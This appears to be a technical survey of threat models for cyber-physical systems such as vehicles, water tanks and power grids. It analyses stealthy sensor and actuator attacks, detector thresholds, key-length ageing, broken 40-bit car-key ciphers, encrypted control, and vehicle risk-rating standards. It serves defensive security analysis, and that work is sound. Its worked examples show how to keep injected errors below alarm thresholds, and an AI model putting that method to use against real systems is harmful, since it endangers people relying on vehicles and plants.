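This is also why the model has to be exact. If the true coefficient in the second line were 0.11 instead of 0.1, the planned commands would no longer quite cancel x₂. The reported quantity x₁ would then grow too, staying at about one-sixtieth the size of x₂. That may be enough to trigger an alarm, but x₂ could reach a dangerous level first. *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) notes that nobody can determine the exact direction for a real plant, which weakens the classic attack. It adds that newer versions work on uncertain systems with very little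 effect on the readings.

In a car, the danger depends on the vehicle's geometry. *Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles* (2024) simulates an attack that holds the measured sideways acceleration at zero. In one case, the hidden sideways speed and turning rate quickly died away. When the front axle was 1.521 m from the centre of gravity, they grew exponentially even though the car itself was stable. The growth rate was 114.6 per second, so they doubled about every 6 milliseconds. A real steering system would probably reach its limits almost at once, and the attack would then show up in the readings.

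A bias injection attacker slowly introduces a constant error into commands, readings or both. In a linear system, a constant error a eventually shifts the state by Gₓ a and the residual by Gᵣ a, where the matrices Gₓ and Gᵣ describe the long-run response. The most damaging stealthy error maximizes ‖Gₓ a‖ while keeping ‖Gᵣ a‖ within the margin m. To find it, the attacker needs these two matrices but not a full step-by-step model. If some constant error moves the state but eventually leaves the residual at zero, the possible damage is unlimited.

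In a covert attack, the attacker changes the commands and subtracts the effects from the sensor readings, so the controller and detector receive the same data as they would without an attack. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) state in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* that such attacks are provably undetectable if the attacker has full knowledge. Teixeira and colleagues include the controller and detector in that knowledge, but in a linear system the attacker needs only the plant model to calculate what to subtract. The attack may therefore require less knowledge than the table indicates.

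An attacker may need more access to stay hidden than to do damage. Anand and colleagues describe an electric motor that reports its speed and torque. An attacker who falsifies only the speed may produce a combination the motor can't achieve, so they have to falsify the torque as well. In a standard test model of a power network, an attacker had to corrupt two additional actuators to stay perfectly hidden for the easiest generator and six for the hardest. Anand and colleagues treat a low number of additional actuators as a sign that an attack is likely. This is reasonable when every channel is equally hard to reach, but one stolen password may give an attacker access to all six.

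### Four attacks on four water tanks

Teixeira and colleagues used a laboratory plant with four tanks and two pumps to stage every attack in the table except the covert one. Upper tanks 3 and 4 drain into lower tanks 1 and 2. Each pump feeds one lower tank and the upper tank on the opposite side. Sensors report the levels in the lower tanks to a remote computer, which controls the pumps over a wireless network.

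Tank levels range from 0 to 30, and a tank that runs dry or overflows is outside the safe set. The alarm threshold was 0.40, the sum of 0.15 for normal operation and a 0.25 margin that the researchers chose for illustration.

| Attack | Time course | Left the safe set? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | About 90% of sensor messages blocked from 100 s | No | None |
| Replay | Old readings from 90 s; water drawn from tank 4 between 100 and 180 s; playback ended at 280 s | Yes, tank 4 emptied | None |
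| Zero-dynamics | False commands to both pumps from 30 s; tank 3 empty at 55 s | Yes | Shortly after the tank emptied |
| Bias injection | Growing error from 70 s; tank 4 overflowed at 225 s; levels back to normal at 350 s | Yes | None |

Denial of service had little effect because the plant was holding constant levels. When a message didn't arrive, the computer used the last reading, which was still nearly correct. Reusing the last reading gives less protection when the process is changing. In ud din and Ahmed's simulation, an attacker withheld the reported lane position during a lane change, and the car strayed up to 1.02 m from its intended path and spent about a second outside the lane. A monitor that checks whether messages arrive detected this attack immediately.

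The replay attacker in the tank experiment stole water from tank 4 and falsified only one of the two sensors. Tank 4 drains into tank 2, so the theft affected only the tank 2 sensor, whose readings the attacker was replacing with old ones. The attacker didn't need a process model to record those readings, but did need to know how the pipes ran to choose the right tank. After closing the tap, the attacker kept replaying the old readings for 100 seconds, until the levels had recovered.

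Constant signal levels also made replay harder to detect. When ud din and Ahmed replayed an old lane position during a lane change, five learned intrusion detectors flagged 65–79% of samples, because the old position didn't match the car's current heading and turning rate. The residual monitor flagged only 8%. A single detection rate for replay would therefore hide large differences between detectors and between operating conditions.

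In the zero-dynamics attack, the residual rose slightly at the start because the hidden pattern assumes a small initial deviation that a normally running plant doesn't have. After 25 seconds, tank 3 was empty. Pump 2 then reached its limit, the plant stopped following the linear model and the residual rose sharply past the threshold. More powerful pumps would have given the attacker more time before this happened.

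The bias attacker made tank 4 overflow in 155 seconds by changing one pump command and one level reading. They then removed the error, and the plant returned to its normal levels with nothing in the alarm record.

The results show that a stealthy attack can cause physical damage on real equipment. They come from one reported run of each attack, so they don't show how often it would succeed. The researchers could also have chosen a smaller margin.

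### A car that drifts across its lane

A simplified lane-keeping system shows how a gradual error escapes the alarm. Let x(k) be the car's distance to the left of the lane centre in metres, with ten steps a second and no noise:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)

u(k) = −0.5 ỹ(k)

The estimator gain is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 0.05 m. The attacker can change only the reported position, and adds an offset to it that grows by 0.02 m per step, so the reported position at step k is ỹ(k) = x(k) + 0.02k.

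At each step, the estimator corrects half of the residual, while the growing offset adds another 0.02 m:

r(k+1) = 0.5 r(k) + 0.02

The residual starts at zero, rises to 0.02 m, then 0.03 m and 0.035 m, and levels off at 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 m. This is below the threshold, so no alarm sounds.

Substituting the false reading into the car's equation shows how its true position changes:

x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) − 0.01k

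After the first few steps, the solution is very close to x(k) = 0.04 − 0.02k. The car reaches the edge of the 0.9 m safe set after 47 steps. After 52 steps, or 5.2 seconds, it is 1 m to the right of the centre, while its reported position is still 0.04 m to the left. If the attacker had added the whole offset of 1.04 m at once, the first residual would have been more than 20 times the threshold.

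For an offset that grows by d metres a step, the residual levels off at d/K, where K is the estimator gain. The attack stays below the threshold if

d < Kτ

With these numbers, the limit is 0.025 m a step, or 0.25 m a second. The condition limits the speed of the drift but not its final size. An attacker working just below this limit would push the car to 0.9 m in about 3.8 seconds. Halving the threshold would extend this to 7.4 seconds, but with real sensor noise it would also produce more false alarms.

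A detector that accumulates residuals over time is better at catching a persistent residual of 0.04 m. Anand and colleagues list several, including the cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector, which subtracts a fixed allowance from each residual and adds up what remains. With an allowance of 0.01 m, the total would climb during this attack and eventually trigger an alarm. But an attacker who slowed the drift to 0.005 m a step would keep the total at zero and still reach 0.9 m in about 18 seconds.

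The drift has no limit because the attacker controls the only measurement of the car's position. Once the offset stops growing, the residual falls back to zero and the car stays where it is. This is the unlimited case of the bias injection attack. A second position sensor that the attacker couldn't alter would limit the size of the error as well as how fast it grows.

### The case for assuming perfect knowledge

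The lane attacker needed to know roughly how fast the offset could grow. According to Anand and colleagues, papers commonly assume an attacker who knows far more, with full knowledge of the plant, controller, detector and alarm threshold. *Risk-based Security Measure Allocation Against Injection Attacks on Actuators* (2023) calls this attacker "omniscient".

Anand and colleagues defend the assumption as a "useful worst-case benchmark". They define an attack's impact as

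I = the largest damage any attack can cause while the detector stays below its threshold

The maximum covers every stealthy attack through the given channels, including those an ignorant attacker might find by luck. If I is small enough to keep the plant safe, no attacker limited to those channels can cause serious damage without triggering an alarm, however much they know. The guarantee therefore still holds if a design document leaks or a contractor is dishonest, which matters for equipment that stays in service for decades.

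But the benchmark is a worst case only for what the attacker knows. Anand and colleagues say that authors also commonly assume an attacker can alter sensors or actuators but not both, which excludes covert attacks. A plant could pass this test and still be defenceless against an attacker who controls the network in both directions.

### Why it can misstate the risk

The impact I measures damage, but a risk estimate also needs a probability. Zografopoulos, Ospina and colleagues (2021) object in *Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* that real attackers on a power grid have limited knowledge. To build an accurate model, an attacker would need the network layout, the electrical properties of the lines and the locations of the measuring instruments. This is hard because the grid covers a large area, operators restrict access to its monitoring systems, and the data an attacker collects contains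 errors. An operator who ranked threats by their effect under perfect knowledge might spend money defending against an attack that almost nobody could carry out and neglect a simpler one.

Assuming a white-box attacker can also make an attack look less likely than it is. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points out that a white-box attack model implicitly assumes high levels of expertise, system knowledge and opportunity. Someone assessing the risk may conclude that few people could meet those conditions and dismiss the attack, which is a mistake if an attacker can get the same result without that knowledge of the system.

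Ud din and Ahmed compared two attackers with different knowledge of the vehicle in a lane-keeping simulation. One knew the vehicle's equations, the estimator gain and the noise statistics. The other had only recordings of normal driving, and used them to fit a statistical model that predicts the next lane position from earlier positions, steering commands and turning rates. Both could read the vehicle's network and change one signal, and both introduced a bias gradually.

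| | Full model | Recordings only |
|---|---|---|
| Largest distance from intended path | 1.25 m | 1.25 m |
| Time outside the lane, of 9.6 s under attack | 9.20 s | 9.21 s |
| Highest alarm rate of any monitor | 2.2% | 2.4% |

The recordings were enough for stealth because, with enough past data, the errors of the statistical model closely match the residual that the detector monitors. The attacker estimated the residual's normal range to within 1% of the true value without ever having access to the detector. During the attack, the residual monitor raised alarms on 0.3% of samples, less than its normal false-alarm rate of 1%.

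This result depends on conditions that favoured the attacker. The attacker could record for a long time without detection, and the driving conditions during the attack resembled those in the recordings. The simulated vehicle was light, slow and linear, and no independent sensor measured its position in the lane. A fast car on a wet road would be harder to predict. Even so, the result is strong evidence against relying on design secrecy when the attacker can read the network, because the attacker without the secrets did just as much damage.

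The result also shows that the three axes aren't independent, because attackers can add to what they know by reading data. How quickly they learn depends on the plant, since a process that hardly changes reveals little about how it would respond to a disturbance. *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (2026) studies an attacker who starts without a model and learns one from intercepted data. This attacker can learn faster by injecting disturbances and observing the response, but large disturbances trigger the alarm, so they have to build the model in stages. An attacker who only listens avoids that risk but has to wait for the process to change enough to learn from it.

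### Degrees of knowledge

Zografopoulos and colleagues replace the single assumption of perfect knowledge with three levels. A strong-knowledge attacker knows the whole system model, a limited-knowledge attacker knows part of it and an oblivious attacker knows none of it. They rate three other properties separately:

- access, meaning whether the attacker has physical possession of the device
- specificity, meaning whether the attacker wants one particular result or any disruption
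- resources, from individuals with little money or equipment to well-funded groups and states.

Only one of their four case studies requires strong knowledge. In another, an oblivious attacker with physical access to a solar inverter alters its firmware. In simulation, the inverter's output oscillated until the inverter disconnected from the local grid. This attacker may know nothing about the grid but must know the inverter well enough to rewrite its firmware. Anyone using these levels in a threat model therefore needs to specify which system or component each level refers to.

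They then calculate risk as

Risk = threat probability × damage

Damage is the sum, over four objectives, of each objective's priority (1 to 4) multiplied by the impact on it (1 to 3). For the inverter, the impact on finances, the lowest priority, is 2 and the other three impacts are 1, so the damage is 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11. With a medium threat probability of 2, the risk is 22. Raising the probability by one level would increase the risk by half, to 33. The attacker's knowledge affects the score only through the threat probability, which the researchers justify rating as "medium" by how hard it is to reach many devices at once.

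Control theorists have tried to define an attacker's partial knowledge more precisely. *Risk Assessment of Stealthy Attacks on Uncertain Control Systems* (2021) describes a "bounded-rational" attacker, who knows the system only to within some range of uncertainty. In *A Zero-Sum Game Framework for Optimal Sensor Placement* (2022), such an attacker knows the network's layout and which part they want to disturb, but not the detector's exact location or the precise dynamics. The defender can then calculate the risk over a range of possible systems instead of a single known one.

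The defender has to choose the range, and according to the 2021 paper, this choice reflects the defender's belief about the attacker's resources. Defenders who overestimate the attacker's uncertainty will underestimate the risk, and they usually have little evidence to check their belief against. A sensible precaution is to repeat the calculation with narrower ranges and see how quickly the risk approaches the perfect-knowledge result.

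Whether a detector works can depend on how much the attacker knows. In *Networked Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems subject to malicious attacks*, Lucia, Sinopoli and Franzè (2016) study a detector that calculates the set of readings possible at the next step and raises an alarm if the reading falls outside it. They argue that an attacker with only partial knowledge doesn't know this set and so can't do serious damage without being detected. An attacker with full knowledge can calculate the same set and always send a reading from inside it.

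In that argument, an attacker either knows the set or doesn't. The attacker in ud din and Ahmed's simulation estimated a similar quantity from recordings alone, accurately enough to avoid the alarms. The two studies use different systems and detectors, so this doesn't disprove Lucia and colleagues' result, but it makes "partial knowledge" a risky basis for a guarantee. A threat model that relies on the attacker's ignorance should also state how long the attacker can record the system's data, and whether the plant behaves predictably enough for the attacker to infer what the designers kept secret from those recordings.

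## Computing power as a limit on attacker and defender

An attacker who has recorded a plant's traffic can spend years analysing it, but one who alters sensor readings in transit to the controller may have only a few milliseconds to change each one. A threat model that gives the attacker's computing power as a single figure leaves out this difference. The defender always has the shorter deadline, because every security check must fit into a control step along with the control calculation.

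### Four jobs and their deadlines

| Job | What the attacker needs first | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering a key | A few intercepted messages | None while the key stays in use |
| Learning a model of the process | Recordings of commands and readings | None while the process stays the same |
| Searching for inputs that work | A copy of the target, or a way to test attempts | None before the attack starts |
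| Reacting to live data | Access, plus the results of the other jobs | One control step |

The first three jobs can run on rented computers long before the attack. Eslami and Yu found their malicious gain by trying 1,000 random candidates, a search that requires no access to a vehicle. Waiting for data often takes longer than the calculation. A black-box attacker, for example, may have to wait for the car to drive past a sign again before testing the next pattern.

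Reacting to live data has the tightest deadline, but it can also require the least computation. To hide an attack on a linear system, the attacker repeats a few matrix multiplications at each step, much as the estimator does. Lesi, Jovanov and Pajic (2018), in *Integrating Security in Resource-Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured a comparable workload on a 96 MHz processor of the kind found in vehicles. One update of a simple controller took about 5 microseconds, while the control loops in their case study run every 20 milliseconds. Altering camera images takes much more computation. On Nguyen and colleagues' small robot, the ten-step image calculation multiplied the processing time by about 35. A short control step therefore protects a vision system somewhat better than a water tank, which it protects very little.

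An attacker who wants to forge messages has to find the key beforehand. In 20 milliseconds, a computer that makes a billion guesses a second can try only 20 million of the 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys.

### How quickly a key ages

A key of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values. An attacker who makes v guesses a second tries all of them in

t = 2ᵇ / v seconds

and finds the right one in half that time on average. At a billion guesses a second, all 40-bit keys take about 1,100 seconds, or 18 minutes. Each added bit doubles the time.

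If the attacker's speed doubles every two years, it doubles 7.5 times over a 15-year service life. By the end, the attacker is 181 times as fast as at the start, and the defender has lost 7.5 bits of protection.

| Key length | Time to try all keys today | Time at the speed reached after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 18 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 48 bits | 3.3 days | 26 minutes |
| 56 bits | 2.3 years | 4.6 days |
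| 64 bits | 585 years | 3.2 years |
| 128 bits | 1.1 × 10²² years | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

An attacker who started on the first day and kept upgrading would have tried about 89% of all 64-bit keys by the end of the 15 years, even though a 64-bit key looks safe in the middle column. Buying more machines has the same effect as waiting for faster ones. In the time one machine takes to try every key of a given length, sixteen machines can try every key four bits longer, and about a thousand can try every key ten bits longer. A 128-bit key is long enough to withstand both faster machines and more of them, as long as the attacker has no better method than trying every key.

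### The 40-bit car key

Many car keys contain a small radio chip, and the car's immobiliser won't let the engine start unless the chip answers correctly. With chips from Texas Instruments, the car sends a 40-bit number, and the chip encrypts it with a secret 40-bit key and returns 24 bits of the result. According to ISE's *Exploiting RFIDs*, Texas Instruments engineers designed this cipher in the early 1990s.

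In *Security Analysis of a Cryptographically-Enabled RFID Device*, Bono, Green and colleagues (2005) worked out the secret design of the cipher and then searched for keys with 16 programmable chips running in parallel. They recovered a key in under an hour from two of the device's responses. They needed two because about 65,000 different keys would produce the same 24-bit response, and a second response almost always leaves only one. Trying every key within an hour takes about 305 million guesses a second, roughly a third of the speed assumed above.

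The researchers then started their own 2005 Ford with a copy of the metal key and a radio that imitated the chip. They had to get within several inches of the original key to read it, but two readings could take as little as a quarter of a second. An attacker could then search for the secret key anywhere, at any time before the theft.

An attacker can do most of the search before going near the victim. The chip responds to any number it receives, so the attacker can choose one number in advance and prepare tables of the responses that different keys would produce. *Fast, Furious and Insecure*, by Wouters, Marin and colleagues, applied this approach to the Tesla Model S key fob. The researchers had expected a newer cipher, but found that the fob still used the 40-bit one. OpenCVE's *CVE-2018-16806* (2018) lists the precomputation as 5.4 terabytes, about the space needed to store every 40-bit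 key once. With the tables ready, the team could clone a fob within seconds, then unlock and start the car.

The fob made the attack easier because it didn't check that the number came from the car. If it had checked, an attacker couldn't have chosen the number and the tables would have been useless. But the attacker could still have listened to a genuine exchange and tried every possible key, so only a longer key would have removed the weakness.

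Bono and colleagues had recommended a public, well-studied cipher with a 128-bit key, and warned that long production cycles could delay a new cipher in a particular make of car for years. ExxonMobil's payment tags used the same chips, but the company could watch for suspicious purchases and disable a tag. A car checks its key offline, so its owner has no such safeguard. Tesla replaced the fob, but the same researchers cracked the replacement in 2019, according to press coverage listed in TU Eindhoven's *Fast, Furious and Insecure*.

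Key length sets only an upper limit on the attacker's work. Wouters and colleagues cite a 2012 attack on Hitag2, another cipher for car keys, that recovered its 48-bit key in under six minutes, whereas trying every key would take more than three days at a billion guesses a second. They also cite Volkswagen Group keyless entry systems that shared one master key, which attackers could extract with commercial programming tools, without a key search.

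### A key chosen for the life of a plant

*Designing Optimal Key Lengths and Control Laws for Encrypted Control Systems* (Teranishi, Sadamoto and colleagues, 2021) calculates the shortest key that protects a particular plant until its owner replaces it, whereas designers usually pick a standard key length. It uses encrypted control, which keeps readings and feedback gains secret even from the remote computer that runs the controller. The plant encrypts its readings, and the remote computer multiplies them by encrypted gains without decrypting either. The plant then decrypts the products and adds them up to get the command. This works with ElGamal encryption because multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted product.

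The attacker wants to learn M = A − B L, the matrix that describes how the plant moves under control, because an accurate model would help in planning a stealthy attack. The attack has three steps:

1. Record N encrypted samples of the plant's state.
2. Decipher them with a computer that performs v operations a second.
3. Estimate M from the deciphered samples by Bayesian estimation, which combines them with anything the attacker already knew.

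Let V(N) be the expected total variance of the estimate, which is large when the estimate is poor, and let D(N, b) be the time needed to decipher N samples with a b-bit key. The designer chooses a service life H and a variance ε below which the estimate would be too good. The system is secure if no number of samples N satisfies both

V(N) < ε and D(N, b) ≤ H

The definition allows the attacker to read some of the data, but deciphering enough samples for a good estimate must take longer than the plant's lifetime.

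The controller matters because it determines how much each sample reveals. If the attacker starts with no knowledge of the plant,

V(N) ≥ n σ² / S(N)

where n is the number of quantities in the state, σ² is the variance of the random disturbances, and S(N) is the expected sum of the squared states over the recorded steps. A controller that holds the plant close to its set point keeps S(N) small, so the attacker needs more samples. The best controller for secrecy is therefore one that engineers might choose anyway to suppress disturbances, if they don't mind how hard it works the actuators.

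The deciphering time depends on whether the key changes. With one fixed key, the attacker breaks it once and reads everything. If the plant updates the key at every step, Teranishi and colleagues assume that the attacker has to break every key separately:

D(N, b) = N W(b) / v

W(b) is the work needed to break one b-bit key with the fastest known conventional method:

W(b) = exp[1.923 (ln 2ᵇ)^(1/3) (ln ln 2ᵇ)^(2/3)]

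It grows much more slowly than 2ᵇ, which is why ElGamal keys have to be far longer than the keys in the earlier table.

The example assumes a plant with two quantities and a service life of 50 years, and an attacker who has Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that performs 442 quadrillion operations a second. The time per key in the table is the 50 years divided by the number of keys.

| Design | Keys to break | Shortest key | Attacker's time per key | Plant's computing time |
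|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed key | 1 | 1,091 bits | 50 years | 2.24 ms |
| Changing keys, weakly damped controller | 18,587 | 734 bits | 24 hours | 0.94 ms |
| Changing keys, best controller | 384,474 | 641 bits | 68 minutes | 0.61 ms |

The last column gives the time for one encryption, one decryption and any key update on a laptop. All three times would fit into a 20-millisecond control step, but plants with more measurements and commands need more operations per step. A controller with ten measured quantities and two commands needs ten encryptions and 20 decryptions. At the speeds Teranishi and colleagues measured, these would take about 6 milliseconds with the shortest key and about 27 with the longest, which would miss the deadline.

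The short key has a serious weakness, though. The updated keys all use the same large prime number, and most of the computation in the fastest method of breaking them depends only on that prime. An attacker can do this part once and reuse the result for every later key. The Logjam attack of 2015 exploited the same kind of reuse in web encryption. The total time would then be far less than 384,474 times the time needed to break the first key, and the 641-bit design could fail long before its 50 years are up. The 1,091-bit design doesn't have this problem because its security never relied on an attacker having to break many keys.

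Even a 1,091-bit key would last 50 years only if the attacker used the same supercomputer throughout. If the attacker's speed doubled every two years, the same work would take about 8.4 years. At that rate, by the formula above, a fixed key would need about 1,800 bits to last 50 years.

Encryption also does not reduce the attacker's disruption resources. A computer can multiply an encrypted number without decrypting it, so an attacker on the network can double a command without knowing its value. Teranishi and colleagues consider only attackers who listen, so a plant that uses their design still needs to authenticate its messages.

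### What a defender can afford to check

A sensor can prove that a reading is genuine by attaching a message authentication code. This is a short number calculated from the reading and a secret key that the sensor shares with the controller. Checking every reading this way can take too much processor time. On the 96 MHz processor that Lesi and colleagues tested, calculating one code took about 100 microseconds, 20 times as long as the controller update.

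Network bandwidth is often a tighter limit than computing power. A standard CAN message carries 64 bits of data, so a 64-bit authentication code needs a second message. Lesi and colleagues modelled a car with eight control units, 70 ordinary messages and eight sensor messages sent every 20 milliseconds. If the sensors signed every reading, the network could no longer deliver all its messages on time. Running the controllers less often would free bandwidth, but the car would drive worse even when not under attack.

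Defenders who lack the computing power to authenticate every sensor reading can authenticate only some of them. This works because a stealthy attacker has to build up an error slowly, and each authenticated reading exposes whatever error has accumulated.

The simplified lane-keeping system with ten steps a second and a 0.05 m alarm threshold shows how much this helps. The estimator corrects half of each residual, so its prediction error e(k) follows

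e(k+1) = e(k) − 0.5 r(k)

The attacker has to keep the residual r(k) within 0.05 m, so e can change by at most 0.025 m a step. At an authenticated step, the attacker can't alter the reading and the residual equals e, so the attacker has to bring e back within 0.05 m before each authenticated step. The estimator's correction then leaves e at no more than 0.025 m.

If the controller checks every tenth reading, the attacker has nine free steps. The most damaging plan is to spend five of them pushing the car away and four letting it return, which gives a peak of

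0.025 + 5 × 0.025 = 0.15 m

This controller keeps the predicted position at the lane centre, so the error e is also the car's real distance from the centre. With no checks, the error could grow without limit. Checking every twentieth reading would allow an error of 0.275 m, and checking once every seven seconds would let the car reach the edge of its 0.9 m safe set.

One authenticated reading isn't always enough. A single reading of the distance to the car ahead doesn't show how fast that car is moving, so the adaptive cruise control in the case study needed at least two authenticated readings in a row. To save space, the sensor calculates one authentication code for the whole group and sends it with the last reading. Lesi and colleagues first chose how large an error each controller could tolerate and then worked out how often to authenticate.

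| Controller | Error allowed under attack | Readings covered | One code every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.4 m in distance, 0.1 m/s in speed | 3 in 5 | 0.1 s |
| Lane keeping | 0.4 m sideways, 0.01 radians in heading | 2 in 10 | 0.2 s |
| Driveline control | 0.02 radians of twist in the drive shaft | 1 in 10 | 0.2 s |

In a simulation without authentication, a stealthy attacker took control of the car's following distance and lane position. With the schedule in the table, the errors stayed within the limits and the network load was 68%. Using spare capacity for extra codes reduced the errors further, and the load rose to 84%, partly because the researchers had also added other traffic.

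Control quality falls only under attack, but the loss isn't negligible. An error of 0.4 m in following distance is probably harmless at normal gaps, but the same error in lane position would use up almost half of a 0.9 m margin, before accounting for wind, bends or the car's own control errors.

### Unlimited computing power but no keys

Lesi and colleagues assume that the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the whole system, including which readings the sensors will authenticate. They also assume that the attacker can't forge an authentication code, because it doesn't have the secret keys.

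Taken literally, these assumptions conflict. An attacker with unlimited computing power could record a few authenticated messages and try every key until one produced the right codes. With a 128-bit key and 64-bit codes, two or three messages would normally be enough to identify the key. Both assumptions can hold if the sensor and controller use a scheme designed to resist unlimited computation, with fresh secret key material for every code, but ordinary authentication codes reuse the same key.

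The attacker is best understood as having unlimited power to plan false readings but limited power to break codes. This is a good model when the key is long, because exhaustive search for a 128-bit key is infeasible, and error limits that hold against an attacker who plans perfectly also hold against less capable ones. With a 40-bit key, the same mathematics would apply, but the protection would last only 18 minutes.

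The length of the code matters less here than the length of the key. An attacker who guesses a 64-bit code at random has one chance in 18 billion billion of being right, and a wrong guess alerts the controller. More computing power doesn't improve those odds, but finding the key does, and the attacker can search for it offline without sending anything.

If the attacker finds the key, they can attach a valid code to every false reading, and the car is as exposed as it would be with no checks. Lesi and colleagues do not consider attackers who block the authenticated messages, arguing that missing messages are easier to detect.

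Their guarantee doesn't depend on keeping the plant's dynamics secret, whereas Teranishi and colleagues aim to hide them. A designer could use both methods, but would need to state how fast an attacker can break the encryption and how long the authentication keys will withstand attack.

### When the mathematics changes

Designers can allow for faster computers because these weaken a key gradually, but they can't predict when someone will find a new mathematical method, which can weaken every key of one type at once.

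In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptography that internet users rely on. These are flaws in the mathematics itself, so they were present from the start. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. Three days earlier, NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other federal bodies had confirmed that the discoveries affect some cryptography now in use, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

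The companies didn't name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. They didn't report an attack on a car, a plant or any other working system. Without the methods, designers can't calculate how many operations an attack would take, so they can't update that figure in the threat model.

In its own statement of 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed "the recent research results reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST appears to be referring to research other than the undisclosed weaknesses. On 30 November, Anthropic had published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, which outside cryptographers judged not to threaten cryptography in use. The joint statement confirms that the undisclosed weaknesses are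 unrelated to those papers. NIST's assessment is therefore evidence about the new standards, but provides little evidence about which older algorithms are now weaker.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used for signatures and key exchange, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thinks RSA, another common method, may be good enough for now. Soghoian reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the sense cryptographers use. That may mean merely that an attack takes less work than it should. These reports are a reason to replace elliptic curves first, but neither the companies nor the agencies have confirmed them.

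A vehicle manufacturer has to act on this uncertainty. If its cars verify software updates with an affected algorithm, an attacker who learned the method might be able to forge an update for every car that trusts the same key. Earlier estimates of the attacker's computing power would then no longer show whether the updates were secure, however long the key.

Valsorda repeats the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A plant's pipes and pumps may hardly change in 20 years, so encrypted readings collected today could still give an attacker an accurate model of the plant long after the operator has changed the encryption. A forged signature, by contrast, is useful only while some machine still accepts the old algorithm, though cars and industrial controllers can keep accepting it for a very long time.

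Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new quantum-resistant encryption standards by the first half of 2027. NIST told organisations to speed up the switch and start with high-risk and critical systems. Operators of long-lived machines will find that pace hard to match because their controllers have limited memory and the switch requires planned outages. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to change algorithms, more than trust in any one of them, as the real measure of readiness.

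A car needs the ability to change its signature algorithm before attackers can forge signatures made with the old one, because the update that installs the new algorithm is signed with the old one. Once attackers can forge that signature, the car can't tell the manufacturer's update from an attacker's, and the manufacturer may have to bring every vehicle into a workshop. If the code that checks signatures is in read-only memory, a remote update can't change it, and the car keeps its original algorithm until someone replaces the chip.

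## Rating an attack by skill, time, equipment and opportunity

Vehicle makers use a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to set security priorities. For example, a manufacturer with a fixed security budget may have to choose between replacing an ageing signature algorithm, protecting its fleet servers and shielding its cameras from bright light. A TARA rates each attack by how hard it is to carry out and how much harm it would do. The usual procedure follows ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 international standard for vehicle cybersecurity.

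### From a headlamp to a risk value

Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, use the standard's own example, a headlamp that receives "on" and "off" requests over the CAN bus. The analysis has eight steps:

1. Asset: the lamp request, which has to arrive unaltered.
2. Damage scenario: the lamp goes out at night and the car hits a tree.
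3. Threat scenario: someone forges an "off" request.
4. Attack path: the attacker takes over the navigation computer by Bluetooth and sends forged requests, which the car's gateway passes on to the lamp.
5. Feasibility, from very low to high: medium.
6. Impact on safety, money, operation or privacy, from negligible to severe: severe for safety.
7. Risk value, from 1 to 5: the matrix below gives 4.
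8. Treatment: the manufacturer avoids the risk (for example, by removing the Bluetooth link), reduces it, shares it or retains it.

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard's example uses the most feasible one, according to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026). The matrix is also only an example, and a manufacturer can set its own.

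### What UN Regulation 155 requires

In many countries, a manufacturer can't get approval for a new type of vehicle without a risk assessment. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires the manufacturer to have a certified cybersecurity management system that covers a vehicle type until the last one leaves the road. The certificate lasts at most three years. For each type, the manufacturer must also perform an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, test the protection and monitor for attacks. It must report to the approval authority at least once a year.

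In the assessment, the manufacturer must consider every threat listed in an annex to the regulation. These include dishonest staff with access to fleet servers, forged satellite-positioning messages and short encryption keys that stay in use too long. The annex has no separate entry for altered road signs, but the manufacturer must also consider any other relevant risk.

The authority tests a sample of the protections, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. If the manufacturer rates a risk too low, it may leave the weakness in place, and the authority may not test for it.

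The regulation doesn't prescribe a scoring method. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely to those of ISO/SAE 21434. The regulation has applied in the European Union to new types of car, van, bus and lorry since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024. Motorcycles and other light vehicles follow on 11 December 2027, according to IGARR's *EU* (2025). Great Britain set 1 June 2026 as the first mandatory date for new types, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs (2023) counted 58 parties applying the regulation in June 2023. The United States isn't one of them, so a robotaxi that operates only there doesn't need this approval.

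### Five factors and a sum

ISO/SAE 21434 suggests three ways to rate feasibility. The most detailed is the attack-potential method, which gives points for five kinds of effort and adds them up. Breier and Hou list the standard's example values:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
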